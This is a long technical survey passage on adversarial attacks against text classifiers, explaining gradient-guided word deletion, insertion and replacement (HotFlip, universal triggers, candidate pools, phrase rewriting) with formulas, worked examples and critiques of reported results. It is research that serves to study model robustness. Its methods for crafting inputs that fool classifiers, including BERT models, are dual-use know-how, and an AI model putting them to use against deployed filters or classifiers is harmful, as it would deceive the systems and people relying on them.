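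Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, extended the analysis to SST. They first used the gradient to build texts that the classifier considers extremely positive or negative, without any real reviews. One positive text begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They then searched for triggers on these artificial texts. "Useless endurance useless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, exactly as much as "worthless endurance useless", which they found with real reviews. The associations are evidently stored in the network, and an attacker can recover them without the data. (Singla and colleagues say that they removed opinion words with the same list, but "useless" and "worthless" got through.)

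The words in the artificial texts had high PMI with their class, averaging the 74th percentile for positive and the 78th for negative. "Dull" and "beautifully" were near the top. High PMI doesn't indicate a fault in a sentiment classifier. "Dull" is common in negative reviews because it expresses a negative opinion, and a good classifier should use it. Singla and colleagues accept that such words are bound to change the sentiment.

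The triggers that express no opinion are more revealing. "Comedy" is a genre, and "blutarsky" is a film character. The trigger "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1%, contains the surnames of two film directors. The classifier probably learned to associate these names with positive sentiment because they appeared in a few favourable training sentences. PMI is an unreliable test of this, because a word that occurs only twice, both times in positive reviews, gets a very high score by chance.

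Li and colleagues looked at PMI and word frequency, and found that the triggers for their LSTMs and convolutional networks consisted largely of words tied to the target class in the training data. The triggers for self-attention networks contained far fewer such words. Ready-made GloVe or FastText embeddings raised the success rate against self-attention networks from 43% to 100% on SST-2, and from 15% to at least 97% on Yelp. Li and colleagues kept these embeddings fixed while training the classifiers, so at least part of the weakness came from the general text used to train the embeddings, rather than from the labelled reviews.

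## Replacing words with the help of the gradient

Replacing a word combines deletion and insertion, because it removes evidence for the right label and can add evidence for the wrong one. Every other word stays in place, so only one embedding in the network's input changes, and the gradient at that position estimates the effect of the change. An attacker who has used the gradient to rank the words by influence can therefore use it again to choose replacements.

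### Matching the signs of the gradient

The attack of Papernot and colleagues on an LSTM works as follows:

1. Select a word in the review.
2. Compute the Jacobian at that word, meaning the derivatives of the classifier's output for the current label with respect to the 128 numbers in the word's embedding.
3. Subtract the embedding of each dictionary word from that of the current word, and keep only the signs of the 128 differences.
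4. Substitute the dictionary word whose signs agree best with the signs of the Jacobian.
5. Repeat with other words until the label changes.

If a derivative is positive, a larger number at that coordinate supports the current label, so the signs agree when the new word has a smaller number there. An attacker moves against the Jacobian because it is the derivative of the output for the current label, but along the input gradient because that is the derivative of the loss.

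No real word is likely to agree at every coordinate. If the signs were coin tosses, the best of 10,000 words would match about 85 of the 128. The rule also ignores distance, so a word that differs slightly from the original in the right direction counts as much as one that differs greatly, although the second would affect the classifier far more.

Papernot and colleagues changed the classifier's label for all 2,000 reviews they attacked by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, so this was about one word in eight. The classifier had been trained on these same reviews and labelled all of them correctly before the attack. It labelled only 78.21% of the 500 test reviews correctly, so it had probably memorised much of its training set. They give no attack results for the test reviews, which could be easier or harder to attack than memorised ones.

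In one review, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the classifier labelled the result as positive. A reader would still take "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" for a complaint, but would also notice the mistake. The rule doesn't require the new word to fit the sentence, and Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

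### Estimating the effect of every replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss. Their derivation starts from one-hot vectors. Replacing word a with word b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's entry from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate is

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the two entries. Word b has a derivative even though it doesn't occur in the review. A network with embeddings uses the one-hot vector to look up the word's embedding, so by the chain rule ∂J/∂x_b equals e_b · ∇J, where e_b is the embedding of b and ∇J is the input gradient at that position. The estimate becomes

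change in J ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇J

Setting e_new to zero gives −e_old · ∇J, the signed product that estimates the effect of deleting a word.

After one forward and one backward pass through the network, an attacker can score every vocabulary word as a replacement at every position. A 19-word sentence and a 10,000-word vocabulary give about 190,000 possible replacements. Wallace and colleagues' search for triggers averages the same kind of score over many reviews, and Arockiaraj and colleagues still used that search in 2026.

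As an example, take a positive review containing "good", with the embedding (1.0, 0.5) and the input gradient (−0.8, 0.3):

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated change in loss | Cosine similarity to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrific | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.1) | −0.27 | 0.99 |
| nice | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| decent | (0.4, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.87 |
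| bad | (−1.0, 0.4) | (−2.0, −0.1) | 1.57 | −0.66 |

For "decent", the estimate is (−0.6)(−0.8) + (0.1)(0.3) = 0.51. "Bad" has by far the highest score, but it reverses the opinion, so the result would not be an adversarial example. (Papernot and colleagues' rule would not separate "nice" from "decent", because both differ from "good" in the right direction at both coordinates.)

To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues require the embeddings of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. This threshold excludes "bad", so the attacker chooses "decent". The new word must also be the same part of speech as the old one and can't be another form of it, and the attacker may not replace very common words such as "the".

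The cosine threshold works here because the invented embeddings put "good" and "bad" on opposite sides, which real embeddings often don't do. In the pretrained vectors Kim used, "good" was the nearest neighbour of "bad", so a threshold strict enough to separate them would also exclude many synonyms.

In a negative review, the gradient at "good" would typically point the other way. If it were (0.8, −0.3), "terrific" would score 0.27 and the other three words would score below zero, so the attacker would strengthen the praise. Ebrahimi and colleagues found such a case when they attacked a convolutional network of Kim's design on SST. The sentence calls *Enigma* "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" made the network label it positive. A reader would still see it as negative, since the praise is sarcastic and concerns only the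 title. Another replacement met all their conditions but produced poor English by changing "exudes" to "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who exudes none of the charm he needs. Under these limits, the attack succeeded on only 2% of the sentences that the network had labelled correctly.

### How far the estimate can be off

Liang and colleagues had already used the same arithmetic to check individual edits. They reasoned that an edit should raise the loss for the original label and lower the loss for the target label. In one encyclopedia entry, they changed two characters to misspell "film" as "flim". The derivatives they report add up to an estimated rise of 0.07 in the loss for the original label, "film", and an estimated fall of 17.5 in the loss for the target label, "company".

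The edit changed the network's prediction from "film", with 99.6% confidence, to "company", with 99.0% confidence. The probability of "film" fell to 1% or less, so the loss for "film" rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than 60 times the estimate. This is the saturation problem, in which the loss is nearly flat when a classifier is almost certain. Liang and colleagues needed only the sign of each estimate, and both signs were correct.

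An attacker can avoid much of this problem when there are many labels by following the gradient of the target label's loss, which is steep when the classifier gives the target a low probability. With only two labels, however, the gradients of the two labels' losses point in exactly opposite directions, so both losses rank the replacements in the same order.

### Choosing several replacements

When one replacement isn't enough, the attacker could take the three highest scores from the original review. But those scores assume that the other words stay the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change and give a sequence of changes the sum of its estimates:

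score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₀ is the original review, x₁ is the review after change c₁, and x₂ is the review after c₁ and c₂. A beam search keeps the sequences of changes with the highest scores and extends each one. With ten sequences and three changes, this takes at most 30 runs and 30 backward passes. Measuring the loss exactly for each of the 190,000 replacements at every step would take up to 5.7 million runs.

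In a test on news articles, the beam search changed characters instead of words. It fooled the network on more than 90% of the articles, even if only errors made with at least 90% confidence are counted. A greedy search, which keeps just one sequence, was less effective, especially at high confidence.

*Elephant in the Room* reports that replacing one word per sentence with HotFlip lowered the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM with attention on MR from 78.8% to 30.1%. Jin and colleagues' attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 49.9% with one replacement. The paper describes no cosine-similarity or part-of-speech limits on HotFlip in this comparison, so many of the replacements may simply have changed the opinion the sentence expressed.

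Yelp reviews were much harder to attack. One HotFlip replacement cut accuracy from 96.8% to 92.5% on reviews of up to 50 tokens and from 97.9% to 90.8% on reviews of up to 200. The Yelp classifiers were trained on 407,000 and 2 million reviews, compared with about 8,000 sentences for MR. *Elephant in the Room* also suggests that restaurant reviews express opinions more plainly than film reviews, using words such as "awesome" and "awful".

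### Candidate pools

An attacker can draw up a short list of permitted words for each position instead of scoring the whole vocabulary and rejecting unsuitable words. Samanta and Mehta fill this candidate pool with synonyms, typos that are real words, and genre keywords. For "good", the synonyms include "nice" and "decent", and the typos include "god" and "goods", which a spell checker would accept.

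The genre keywords rely on some words being praise in one genre and criticism in another. For example, "The movie was hilarious" is a compliment to a comedy but an insult to a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre will probably have learned that "hilarious" is positive, since it usually is.

To find such words automatically, Samanta and Mehta count how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. A word is distinctive of a class if it is frequent there and rare in the other class. They then add words to the pool P with the formula

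P = P ∪ {δ_j ∩ δ_{i,k}}, with i ≠ j

where i is the label of the review, j is the opposite label and k is the genre. The set δ_j contains the words distinctive of the opposite label across all films, while δ_{i,k} contains the words distinctive of the review's own label within its genre. For a negative review of a horror film, the formula selects words that are typical of positive reviews in general but of negative reviews of horror films. "Hilarious" would belong to both sets. Adding it should push the classifier towards the positive label while a reader who knows the genre sees another complaint.

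This is a clever way to separate the classifier's associations from the reader's, but it relies on word counts. A word could enter both sets because of a popular actor or a few unusual films, even if it means the same thing in that genre as elsewhere. Samanta and Mehta also tested only action films, comedies and dramas, not the horror example.

The program picks the word with the lowest contribution C from the pool, as it does for insertions. For word counts, HotFlip makes the same choice, because the estimated change in the loss is C(old) − C(new) and C(old) is the same for every candidate.

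A genre keyword must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, but synonyms and typing errors need not be. In a tweet from the second experiment, "charger broke" became "charger damage". Typing errors are riskier still, because they can change the meaning. In a favourable review of a vampire film, "this one is a real winner" became "this one is a real whiner". A hurried reader may overlook the change, but taken literally it turns the compliment into an insult. In the same review, "vicious blood suckers" became "horrible blood suckers", which is harmless because the adjective describes the vampires, not the film.

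### Shifting the vectors before looking for words

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), Zhitao Gong and colleagues reverse the procedure, shifting the embeddings first and then looking up the nearest real words. They use both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels, as *TextBugger* (2018) explains.

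With the embeddings in the table above, the choice of replacement depends on the step size ε. The signs of the gradient at "good" are (−1, +1), so a step of ε = 0.1 leads from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6), where the nearest word is still "good". With ε = 0.2 the nearest word is "nice", with ε = 0.5 it is "decent", and with ε = 2 it is "bad". The same ε applies to every word in the review, so a value that suits one word may not suit another.

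Gong and colleagues reported very high-quality results on IMDB and news texts after changing only a few words. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", and planned to submit a full version later. Liang and colleagues looked at some of the published examples and found many changes that made the text unnatural.

Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, also shift the embeddings, but replace only some of the words. They call their method global search. It adds a shift δ to the embeddings E of the whole review and adjusts it step by step, using the gradient of

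(f(E) − f(E + δ))² + λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂‖E − (E + δ)‖

where f is the classifier's output. The squared term measures the change in the output, and the other terms should keep the shift small. After each step, the program records the real word nearest to each shifted vector. Once the shifted vectors receive the wrong label, it starts replacing words in the review, beginning where the shift is longest. At each position it uses the last word it recorded, or an earlier one if the last is too far from the original. It stops when the label changes, and gives up if it has replaced more than a set share of the words.

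The paper can't have used exactly this formula. E − (E + δ) equals −δ, so the two penalties are the same quantity. The search also starts at δ = 0, where the gradient of the squared term is zero and would give no direction for the first step.

### Greedy and global search

Tsai and colleagues compared global search with a greedy search that goes through the review from beginning to end. For each word, the greedy search tries up to 20 neighbours with the same part of speech and within a maximum distance, and keeps the one that moves the output furthest towards the wrong label. They describe the greedy search as a white-box attack, but it needs only the classifier's outputs and word embeddings.

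The target was a convolutional network that labelled 90% of IMDB test reviews correctly. On 500 correctly labelled reviews, global search fooled the network 72% of the time and greedy search 65%. Randomly swapping two letters in half the words fooled it only 6% of the time. Greedy search had to be allowed to replace up to 20% of the words. With a limit of 10%, its success rate fell to 18%, whereas global search still did well.

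The greedy search accepts any replacement that helps even a little, so it uses up its allowed replacements near the start of the review. One positive review recommends a terrible film to anyone who wants a good laugh. It begins "as long as you go into this movie knowing that it's terrible", which the greedy search changed to "as long as you leave into this blockbuster telling whether it's horrendous". The global search changed only "bad acting" to "worse acting" and the final exclamation mark to "yes".

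In a survey that covered only two reviews, 15 volunteers rated the global edits 4.4 out of 5 on average for similarity to the original, and the greedy edits 2.9. They identified the original sentiment 83% of the time after global search and 30% after greedy search.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of global search. The greedy search went through the words in reading order, while global search began with the most sensitive positions. A greedy search through ranked words would avoid crowding the replacements at the start of the text, and Yoo and colleagues found that ranking reduces the number of replacements. Global search also had no part-of-speech rule, which gave it more words to choose from.

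*Elephant in the Room* tested several of these methods on the same classifier, the LSTM with attention trained on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. It adjusted each attack until accuracy fell from 96.8% to 72–76%, then used BLEU to measure how much of the original wording remained in the reviews that fooled the classifier. BLEU counts shared words and word sequences, and identical texts score 100.

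| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, then nearest words | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepFool, then nearest words | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 75.3% | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, without gradients | 73.6% | 88.5 |

A BLEU score of about 3 means that almost nothing of the review is left. Even a weak attack with the sign method, which lowered the accuracy only to 93.0%, reduced the BLEU score to 34.6. Replacing words one at a time, as Tsai and colleagues do, preserves much more of the text. HotFlip does better still, probably because it compares real words from the start. The other methods first find a harmful point in the embedding space, and the real word nearest to it may not have the same effect.

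HotFlip was also the fastest of the three best methods. On Yelp reviews of up to 200 tokens, it took 0.6 seconds per review, compared with 8.0 for the attack by Jin and colleagues and 13.8 for the one by Tsai and colleagues.

### Replacing phrases

HotFlip's formula compares two embeddings at one position, so it doesn't directly apply when a phrase and its replacement have different lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an inserted character as a series of replacements, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. In a review, changing the number of words would shift every later word, and the estimate would have to sum many large changes. Attackers therefore choose new phrases by hand or test them by running the classifier.

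Liang and colleagues replaced a phrase by hand in a positive review of a music player. The reviewer likes being able to find tracks by composer, which is useful "when the actual composer is different from the artist". Changing "different from" to "not" barely altered the meaning, but the word-level convolutional network's prediction went from positive with 83.9% confidence to negative with 92.0% confidence.

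They chose "not" because it was the top hot training phrase for negative product reviews. The log-odds of the positive label fell by 4.1, more than after either deletion but less than after inserting "boring" or the clause with "awesome and amazing". The reviewer isn't denying anything about the product, so the network was reacting to the word itself rather than to what it negates. A thesaurus probably wouldn't list "not" as a synonym for "different from", and an attack limited to single words couldn't replace the two-word phrase.

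In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) automate phrase replacement without gradients. A grammar program divides the review into phrases, and the attacker ranks them by how much hiding each one lowers the probability of the correct label. Starting with the most influential phrase, the attacker leaves a blank in its place. BART, a language model that can fill gaps of any length, then generates 5,000 candidates that fit the surrounding words, each at most three tokens longer than the original phrase.

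A filter then removes candidates that probably change the sentiment. Lei and colleagues train a language model to predict hidden words in reviews with a given label. For each candidate phrase b, they compute

R = L(b | original label) / L(b | other label)

where L is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the phrase's tokens, hiding one token at a time. With more than two labels, the denominator uses the most probable of the others. A candidate passes if R is at least 1. If a phrase has a likelihood of 0.002 in negative reviews and 0.001 in positive ones, R is 2, so the attacker may use it in a negative review but not in a positive one. Of the phrases that pass, the attacker picks the one that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label.

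The filter rules out the most obvious way to fool a classifier, which is to use phrases typical of the wrong label. Even so, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of Yelp reviews with BERT as the target. The large number of candidates was essential, since the success rate was only 38.8% with 10 candidates per phrase and 83.7% with 50. The attack is slow as a result, taking about one minute per review.

In one positive review, "I love this place" became "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". BERT labelled the new version negative, apparently misled by "can't", although the phrase is strong praise. The filter preserves the sentiment but not the facts, as the invented name shows. In a complaint about the quality of a restaurant's food, "really plummeted" became "also somewhat plummeted", which is milder but still negative.

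Lei and colleagues tested the filter indirectly by training classifiers on only the edited reviews, with their original labels, and testing them on ordinary Yelp reviews. An edit that changes the sentiment makes the original label wrong, which should make the classifier less accurate. Accuracy was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it, a small difference in the expected direction. Human readers judged 77.1% of the filtered edits consistent with the original sentiment, compared with 49.8% for CLARE, a rival attack that changes single words and checks only that the texts are similar overall.

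### A gradient attack on tweets

*Breaking BERT* (2025) combines a gradient ranking with the synonym search of Jin and colleagues. It tries to make a BERT model that labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative label negative tweets as neutral or positive. The attack first expands slang and corrects spelling. It then averages the gradients of each word's pieces to rank the words, and discards common words and those below a threshold.

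The attacker chooses the replacements without using the gradient. Synonyms with the same part of speech come from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and the attacker rejects any that lower an automatic similarity score to 0.9 or less, then runs BERT on each remaining version of the tweet. If none changes the label, the attacker keeps the version for which BERT's confidence in "negative" is lowest and continues with the next word. HotFlip's formula could score all the synonyms without these extra runs, but it would only estimate the results that running the model gives exactly.

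The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86% of those that BERT had labelled negative, with an average of about two replacements each. But a tweet also counted as a success if it kept its negative label with a confidence below 0.5, which is possible with three labels. Accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. If these accuracy figures cover the whole collection of 27,481 tweets, the attack added about 2,760 errors, little more than half the number of successes. The remaining successes must include tweets whose label didn't change and tweets that BERT had already mislabelled.

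Some of the edits are convincing, such as "too infirm to go outside" for "too sick to go outside". Others read badly because the synonym list ignores context. In a tweet complaining about a photograph, the attack changed "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality". "Pretty" meant "fairly" there, but the attack replaced it with a word of praise. A reader would still recognise the complaint, because the tweet goes on to call the picture "probably the worst" its owner has posted, but few people would write "awesomely iffy".

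## The three edits combined and their effect on movie reviews

Samanta and Mehta's program edits a review one word at a time, choosing the deletion, insertion or replacement that suits each word, until the classifier's label changes.

### One edit per word

The program records the label that the classifier gives to the review and ranks the words by their contribution to that label. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it then repeats these steps:

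1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, delete it.
2. Otherwise, take the word from the candidate pool that contributes least to the label. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate before the original.
3. If neither rule applies, replace the original word with the candidate.
4. Run the classifier again and stop if the label has changed.

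Suppose a linear classifier based on word counts labels the review "A really weak comedy with a tired script and few laughs" as negative with a probability of 88%, or log-odds of 2.0. Each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds: 1.0 for "really", 0.8 for "weak", 0.6 for "tired" and 0.5 for "few". Ranking the words by gradient gives the same order, because each word's gradient score is its amount multiplied by the probability of the positive label.

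| Word | Edit | Change in log-odds | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| really | Delete it | −1.0 | 73% |
| weak | Insert "truly" before it | −0.5 | 62% |
| tired | Replace it with "tried" | −0.8 | 43% |

The label is now positive, so the program stops before it reaches "few". The review now reads "A truly weak comedy with a tried script and few laughs", which a person would still take for a complaint with a typo. The first two edits together only replace "really" with "truly", but this classifier associates "really" with negative reviews and "truly" with positive ones.

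The search is greedy and never returns to a word. It ranks the words only once, before the first edit, and keeps every edit, even one that makes the classifier more confident in the original label. It can't skip a word, so it must delete each one it reaches, replace it, or insert another in front of it. If the first few edits fail, the search moves on to words with less and less influence on the classifier, and the text drifts further from the original.

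### Results on IMDB

Samanta and Mehta looked up the genre of each film in the IMDB collection and kept the reviews of action films, comedies and dramas. Their classifier was a convolutional network that took word counts as input. They attacked the test reviews twice, with and without genre keywords in the candidate pool.

| Attack | Accuracy | Reviews whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.53% | – |
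| Without genre keywords | 57.31% | 42.76% |
| With genre keywords | 32.55% | 90.64% |

Genre keywords more than doubled the number of changed labels. Samanta and Mehta also plotted the number of successful attacks against the number of edits, and the version with genre keywords had more successes at every point.

The keywords may have helped for the intended reason, that the classifier ignores how a word's meaning depends on genre. But they also enlarged the candidate pool, and all of them were typical of the opposite label across the whole collection, so they could have fooled the classifier even if genre made no difference. Separating the two explanations would require a control, such as the same number of words typical of the opposite label but chosen without regard to genre.

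The number of reviews is uncertain. Samanta and Mehta report 22,500 positive and 22,500 negative reviews in each of the training and test sets, or 90,000 in total. But Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* has only 25,000 labelled reviews in each set, and the genre filter must have removed some of those.

### Wrong labels that became right

Accuracy was still 32.55% after the attack had changed 90.64% of the labels, because the program tries to change the predicted label whether or not it is correct. The classifier had mislabelled 25.47% of the reviews before the attack, and with only two labels, changing a wrong one makes it right.

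Samanta and Mehta don't do the calculation, but their figures allow a rough check. If the attack changed right and wrong labels at the same rate, the accuracy afterwards would be

0.7453 × 0.0936 + 0.2547 × 0.9064 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%, close to the reported figure. The first term covers the correct labels that survived and the second covers the wrong labels that became right.

The same figures can be used to calculate how often the attack changed right and wrong labels. Let r be the share of all reviews whose label went from right to wrong, and w the share whose label went from wrong to right. Then r + w = 90.64%, and r − w is the fall in accuracy, 41.98 points, so r = 66.3% and w = 24.3%. The attack therefore changed 89% of the right labels and 96% of the wrong ones. Without genre keywords, the rates were 40% and 50%. Wrong labels were probably easier to change because the classifier was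 less sure of them.

More than a quarter of the reviews with changed labels are therefore not adversarial examples, since the edit changed the classifier's label from wrong to right. But the accuracy of 32.55% understates the attack's strength. Leaving alone the reviews that the classifier already got wrong would have reduced accuracy to about 8%.

### A weak classifier

An accuracy of 74.53% is poor for this collection, where guessing gives 50%. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Johnson and Zhang, 2014) reports error rates on IMDB of 11.36% for a linear classifier that uses only single words and between 7.67% and 8.66% for convolutional networks. The error rate of Samanta and Mehta's network was more than twice that of the linear classifier. The genre filter left their network fewer reviews to train on, but that is unlikely to explain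 the whole difference.

The input may be part of the problem. The filters in Johnson and Zhang's best single-layer networks for IMDB spanned three neighbouring words in a review, but neighbouring entries in a list of word counts are adjacent only in the vocabulary. If Samanta and Mehta's filters slide over such a list, each window combines unrelated words.

A classifier this inaccurate is likely to give many reviews a probability near 50%, so a few edits are enough to change the label. The success rate of about 89% may therefore not carry over to better models. Other gradient-ranked attacks succeed against accurate classifiers, though usually on fewer reviews. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) tested Yoo and Qi's attack on a BERT-type model that labelled 93% of IMDB reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded 76.1% of the time.

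### The comparison with TextFool

Samanta and Mehta compare their program with TextFool, their reimplementation of the attack by Liang and colleagues. TextFool changed only 0.64% of the IMDB labels and lowered accuracy from 74.53% to 74.13%. They warn that their reimplementation may not be exact, because they found the original heuristics poorly explained.

The reimplementation can't have been close to the original. Liang and colleagues needed 15 minutes per text by hand, so 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours. The published examples also suggest that the reimplementation sometimes made edits that worked against the attack. In a negative review of a comedy, it changed "epic vision" to "fail vision" and inserted "false" before "meaningful whole". Liang and colleagues would have inserted phrases typical of positive reviews. Unless the classifier had mistaken this review for a positive one,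 "fail" and "false" probably supported the label that the attack was meant to change.

The name *textfool* adds to the confusion. It belongs to a program on GitHub that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. Samanta and Mehta cite the program as code written along the lines of Liang and colleagues' ideas, but according to its documentation, it has "no relationship" to the Liang paper.

TextFool's documentation gives an expected success rate of about 17% on tweets, using a classifier that predicts whether the author is male or female. Samanta and Mehta used the same collection for their second experiment, where their own program changed 58.53% of the labels and lowered accuracy from 63.43% to 50.10%. For TextFool they report a "ratio" of 0.03. This is probably a proportion, meaning 3%, because 0.03% would be less than one of the 2,004 test tweets, and accuracy fell by 0.20 points, or about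 four tweets. Even 3% is far below 17%. The classifiers were different, but the gap is another reason not to treat the TextFool results as a measure of either earlier method.

### Three edits by hand

Liang and colleagues' own combined attack is better represented by an encyclopedia entry about the Old Harbor Reservation Parkways, three roads in Boston. The character-level network classified it under buildings with 83.7% confidence. They made three changes:

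- They deleted "historic" from "three historic roads".
- They inserted an invented sentence about exhibitions of Navy aircraft.
- They replaced a letter in "Castle", part of the name of an island, with a similar-looking character.

Separately, the deletion lowered the network's confidence by 27.3 points, the insertion by 17.5 and the misspelling by 10.1, but no single edit changed the label. Together, the three edits made the network classify the entry under means of transportation with 95.7% confidence.

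Together, the three edits lower the log-odds of the original label by at least 4.7, while their separate effects of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 add up to only 3.0. One reason may be that the network has 14 classes. While the target class is very improbable, raising its score takes little probability away from the original label. The same insertion has more effect once other edits have weakened the original label and made the target a probable alternative. A sentiment classifier with two labels has only one alternative to the original label, so combining edits may gain less there.

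In their 26 attacks on encyclopedia entries, Liang and colleagues inserted an average of 2.5 phrases, modified 1.0 hot sample phrases and removed 0.6. They used all three kinds of edit in ten cases, two kinds in eight and one kind in the other eight. The network's average confidence in the target label after the attack was 84.7%.

Half of these cases come from a single entry, which Liang and colleagues moved from means of transportation to each of the 13 other classes. Each attack on it needed an average of 3.5 inserted phrases, compared with 1.5 for the other 13 entries. All 26 attacks reached their target class, but a person who can keep revising a text will fail less often than a program with fixed rules, so this result can't be compared with Samanta and Mehta's success rate. Liang and colleagues also give no success rate for reviews, and each review they present needed only one kind of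 edit.

### How much each kind of edit contributes

Samanta and Mehta don't break down their results by type of edit, but replacement probably accounted for most of the effect, because the rules for deletion and insertion apply to so few words.

Most other attacks only replace words. *AdvExpander* (2020) explains that insertion and deletion are less popular because they are more likely to make an adversarial example invalid. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) measured replacement and insertion separately. Its attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them. It then puts a blank in place of a word or beside it, and BERT suggests up to 50 words to fill the blank. An automatic similarity measure filters out suggestions that change the text too much. The attacker runs the classifier on the rest and keeps the most effective one. The attack needs the classifier's output probabilities but not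 its gradients. The table shows accuracy on MR's one-sentence reviews after the attack.

| Permitted edits | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| Replacement only | 24.2% | 20.8% | 44.1% |
| Insertion only | 19.1% | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Either one at each word | 15.1% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| Both at each word | 7.5% | 7.9% | 19.2% |

Insertion was slightly more effective than replacement against the two older networks and clearly more effective against BERT. Allowing both edits at the same word worked best, partly because it lets the attacker change more of the text.

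With BERT as the target, an attacker free to use either or both edits fooled the classifier on 24.3% of sentences where replacement alone had failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone had failed. Cases like the Boston parkways, where each edit fails alone but a mix succeeds, made up only 5.7% of sentences for BERT and about 3% for the other two networks. Having several edits helped mainly because one often worked where another did not.

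The words this attack inserts carry meaning. In one example, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, although two of the three added words, "lovely" and "pleasant", are praise.

Ni and colleagues add deletion to the mix. (They write that nobody had combined the three edits before, but both Liang and colleagues and Samanta and Mehta had done so in 2017.) Their program proposes one random edit at a time, usually at an influential word, and then accepts or rejects it at random. The chance of acceptance depends partly on how the edit changes the score

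R + λ · similarity

where R is the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels, λ is a weight and the similarity is between the edited text and the original. R stops rising when the probability of the correct label has fallen to 1/K, where K is the number of labels. In a two-label classifier that happens at 50%, and from then on only similarity can improve the score. Unlike Samanta and Mehta's loop, the program can undo an earlier edit. It finally selects the successful version with the fewest changes. On IMDB, it fooled both classifiers on every review they tested, taking about 159 seconds per review with the BERT-type model.

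Ni and colleagues compared the edits by varying how often the program proposed each one. They used news articles, not reviews, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words and kept the similarity above 0.5.

| Replacements | Insertions | Deletions | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 69.1% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
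| 40% | 30% | 30% | 94.1% | 15.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 93.1% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 91.1% | 12.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 87.0% | 14.3% |

In Ni and colleagues' tests, the best mixture of edits succeeded 7 points more often than replacement alone, and a mixture with 60% replacements also needed fewer changes. Their success rate fell sharply without any replacements. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) found a similar advantage in combining replacement and insertion with a third edit that merges neighbouring words into one.

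Deletion's share of the benefit is unclear, because the program proposed insertions and deletions equally often in every experiment. It also carries out only one in k of the deletions it proposes, where k is the number of top-ranked candidate words it considers for the other edits. The rule exists because deleting a given word always produces the same text, whereas an insertion or replacement can produce many different ones. Deletions therefore made up a smaller share of the edits than the table suggests, and most of the gain over replacement alone probably came from insertions.

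## Whether the edited reviews keep their meaning

An attacker has fooled a classifier only if the new label is wrong. If an edit changes what a reader would conclude from the review, the new label may well be right. *Elephant in the Room* points out that attacks would be trivial without this condition, since replacing "amazing" with "awful" should change the label. Ebrahimi and colleagues also expect a classifier to change its label when "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie". Milder changes are harder to judge. If "good" becomes "tolerable", some readers will still call the review positive and others won't, so neither label is clearly an error.

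### Appearance, meaning and sentiment

Researchers often call an edit harmless without specifying in what sense. An edited review may look untouched, mean the same as the original, or only express the same overall opinion. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) draw similar distinctions in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and add limits on grammatical errors and the number of changed characters.

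Keeping a review's meaning is a stricter standard than keeping its sentiment, because an edit can change what the review says without changing whether it is positive or negative. A review that looks unedited may have lost both, since changing one letter can turn a word into its opposite. The table applies these three standards to some published edits.

| Edit | Looks untouched | Same meaning | Same sentiment |
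|---|---|---|---|
| "a real winner" → "a real whiner" | To a hurried reader | No | Reversed in the sentence, kept in the review |
| "vicious blood suckers" → "horrible blood suckers" | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| "a meaningful whole" → "a greatly meaningful whole" | Slightly odd | Criticism softened | Yes |
| "a good name" → "a terrific name" | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| "surprisingly romantic ride" → "surprisingly sappy motorbike" | No | No | No |

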